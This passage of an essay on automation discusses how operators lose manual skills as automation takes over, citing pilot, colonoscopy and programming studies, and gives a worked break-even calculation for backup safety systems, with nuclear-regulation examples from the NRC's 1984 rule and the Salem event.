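Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who was once an expert may be close to a beginner by the time the controller fails. The operator also usually has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which requires more skill than running it normally. They have to work out what the process has been doing, which someone already controlling it by hand would know. Sites also cannot rely on people to notice the failure, because even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display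 where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour.

Bainbridge also warned that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which the next generation of operators would not have. Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process manually for a short time every shift or, if that was not possible, having them practice on a simulator.

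The best measurements come from airline pilots. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots hand-fly a precision approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did, as Bainbridge would have expected.

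Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a more uneven pattern among 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments. The group was small, but the result suggests that a manual fallback drill that only rehearses turning valves may leave out the skill that fades most, working out what is happening.

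Studies of AI assistance have found similar results. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

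For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. This is closer to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, because these programmers had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one. Neither study involved industrial equipment, and an hour of programming is very different from years in a control room. Still, they suggest that a learned controller that advises operators could weaken their judgement even while they remain nominally in charge.

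### How much practice keeps a skill

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined the results of many experiments on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people had done right after training.

The clearest comparison of practice schedules comes from research on cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which, like a manual takeover, is physical, urgent and rare. Anderson, Sebaldt and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to short practice sessions at different intervals and tested them after a year.

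| Time between practice sessions | Share who performed excellently after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Annual training, a common choice for emergency drills, gave the worst result. Monthly practice did much better, but two in five people still fell short of excellent. The standard was demanding, however, and a crew with a printed procedure and an hour to spare can hesitate more safely than someone treating a cardiac arrest.

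Official minimums are based more on judgement. US airline pilots must make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. A US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active licence, although the automatic systems are working for most of that time. A plant can find its own interval by timing a crew in a manual drill, waiting three months and timing it again. If the second drill takes longer than the site can allow, the drills need to be more frequent.

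### A break-even calculation

Whether a backup is worth its cost depends on how much harm it can be expected to prevent in a year:

benefit = demands per year × chance the controller fails × harm × chance the backup works

The backup pays for itself if this is more than

upkeep + (spurious actuations per year × cost of each)

In a hypothetical case, a tank needs its overflow protection ten times a year, and its controller fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed. A backup costs $5,000 a year, including testing and a share of the purchase price. It also stops the pump needlessly once every ten years. Each needless stop costs $20,000, which adds an average of $2,000 a year and brings the total to $7,000 a year.

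The backup fails by itself on 1 demand in 100. It also fails whenever the cause of the controller's failure disables the backup too. If *s* is the share of controller failures with such a cause, the chance that the backup works when needed is 0.99 × (1 − *s*). The table shows the yearly benefit for three overflows: water in a field ($50,000), petrol at an isolated depot ($2 million), and petrol next to houses ($500 million).

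| Controller failures that also disable the backup | Water, $50,000 | Isolated petrol, $2 million | Petrol near houses, $500 million | Harm at which the backup breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $495 | $19,800 | $4.95 million | $707,000 |
| 15% | $421 | $16,830 | $4.21 million | $832,000 |
| 50% | $248 | $9,900 | $2.48 million | $1.4 million |
| 90% | $50 | $1,980 | $495,000 | $7.1 million |

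For the water tank, this backup costs more than it saves, however independent it is of the controller. A cheaper backup would make more sense there. A plain float switch that cost $200 a year and never stopped the pump needlessly would break even at about $20,000 of harm. At the isolated depot, the backup is worth having if it shares 50% of the controller's failures, but not if it shares 90%. Near the houses, even a backup that shares 90% of the controller's failures saves seventy times its cost.

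That last result can lead an operator to buy a poor backup, so it is more useful to compare the backup with a better one. Suppose a second identical channel would share 15% of the controller's failures and otherwise fail on 1 demand in 1,000, while a float switch would share only 2% and otherwise fail on 1 in 100. The float switch would prevent about $605,000 more harm a year than the second channel near the houses, and about $2,400 more at the isolated depot. These amounts are the most the operator should pay each year for the extra diversity.

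Spurious actuations matter most in the middle of the range. If the backup stopped the pump needlessly once a year instead of once every ten years, the break-even harm with no shared failures would rise from $707,000 to $2.5 million, and the isolated depot would do better without the backup. The calculation treats a loss of $500 million as only 500 times as bad as a loss of $1 million. A company that would not survive the larger loss, or a town that would lose lives, has reason to pay more than the calculation implies.

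The NRC made a similar calculation for the 1984 rule. At Westinghouse reactors, it expected the backup to cut the yearly chance of a severe accident of this type from 3.7 in 100,000 to 0.58 in 100,000. Over 30 years, with the harm set at $10 billion, the benefit per reactor was

(3.7 − 0.58) × 10⁻⁵ × 30 × $10 billion ≈ $9.4 million

The expected cost was $2.8 million, so the backup would have broken even at about $3 billion of harm. Using the same method, the agency estimated that automatic boron injection in new General Electric reactors would cost $5.0 million per reactor and prevent only $2.8 million of harm, because the other measures had already removed most of the risk.

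### Spending the money on the main system instead

The best argument against backups also follows from the formula. An operator who halves the number of demands, or the chance that the controller fails, prevents half of the harm without buying a second system. Campbell (2022), in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, makes this case for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body. An unnamed utility told the institute that digital upgrades to its feedwater and turbine controls had cut the reactor trips associated with those controls by 74% to 95%. The figures are the utility's own, and the upgrades were to ordinary controls rather than protection systems, but each avoided trip still means one fewer occasion on which the rods could stick.

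Campbell argues that compulsory diversity adds equipment, engineering and maintenance costs, makes plants more complex, and can still fail to protect against errors in the requirements that both systems share. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2021) proposed hazard analysis as an alternative. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, identify the commands that could lead to them, and work out what could cause each command. They then score the safeguards against a target that depends on the plant's risk. Diversity is one possible safeguard, but the method does not require it.

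The industry also says the old policy delayed safer equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, published in 2018, blames "outdated and unwieldy" regulations for leaving US reactors behind those of Japan, France, Britain and others. Thomas and Scarola, writing for a national laboratory, agree that the problem of shared digital failures led some owners to defer upgrades, so the delay is more than a lobbying claim. But diversity may not be the main cause. Britain is on the institute's list of leaders even though Sizewell B has a second protection system without computers. The institute also mentions the lack of new US reactors, and an upgrade that cost more than $200 million would have deterred owners under any policy.

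Some of the industry's best evidence comes from the 1984 rule. Automatic trips fell from about four per reactor a year in 1983 to one every two years from 1997, and the NRC concluded that this drop had reduced risk more than the required backups had. With an eighth as many trips, the expected benefit of the Westinghouse backup falls from $9.4 million to about $1.2 million, less than its expected cost of $2.8 million.

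However, that result assumes the main trip system fails on only 3 demands in 100,000, and nobody had been able to test such a figure. *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports that estimates of the yearly failure rate before the rule ranged from 1 in 1,000 to less than 1 in 10 million. It quotes a 1977 article in EPRI's journal whose title described the issue as a "nonproblem".

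Six years later, at the Salem plant in New Jersey, both of a reactor's trip breakers failed to open on an automatic signal, and an operator tripped the reactor by hand 30 seconds later. The breakers' mechanisms had stuck, and What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event* lists excessive wear from improper maintenance among the causes. The failure was less dangerous because the reactor was at low power.

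By 1995, Westinghouse trip systems had failed once in 10,182 demands, counting Salem. A later NRC model estimated the chance of failure at about 1 in 48,000, but it used component failures since 1984 and so excluded Salem. With the rate from the full record, the benefit of the Westinghouse backup rises from $1.2 million to about $3.8 million, which again exceeds its cost even with the lower number of trips. One failure is a weak basis for a rate, but the decision should not depend on whether an analyst leaves that failure out.

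A backup protects against the reliability estimate being wrong, so an operator cannot use that estimate to show that the backup is unnecessary. The NRC's 2023 policy still requires a diverse backup where nothing else adequately covers a significant risk. Hazard analysis is worth paying for whether or not the policy requires a backup, because it can find mistakes in the requirements before engineers build them into the system. An operator who wants to spend less on backups can start by reducing the number of demands, because a plant can count those every year.
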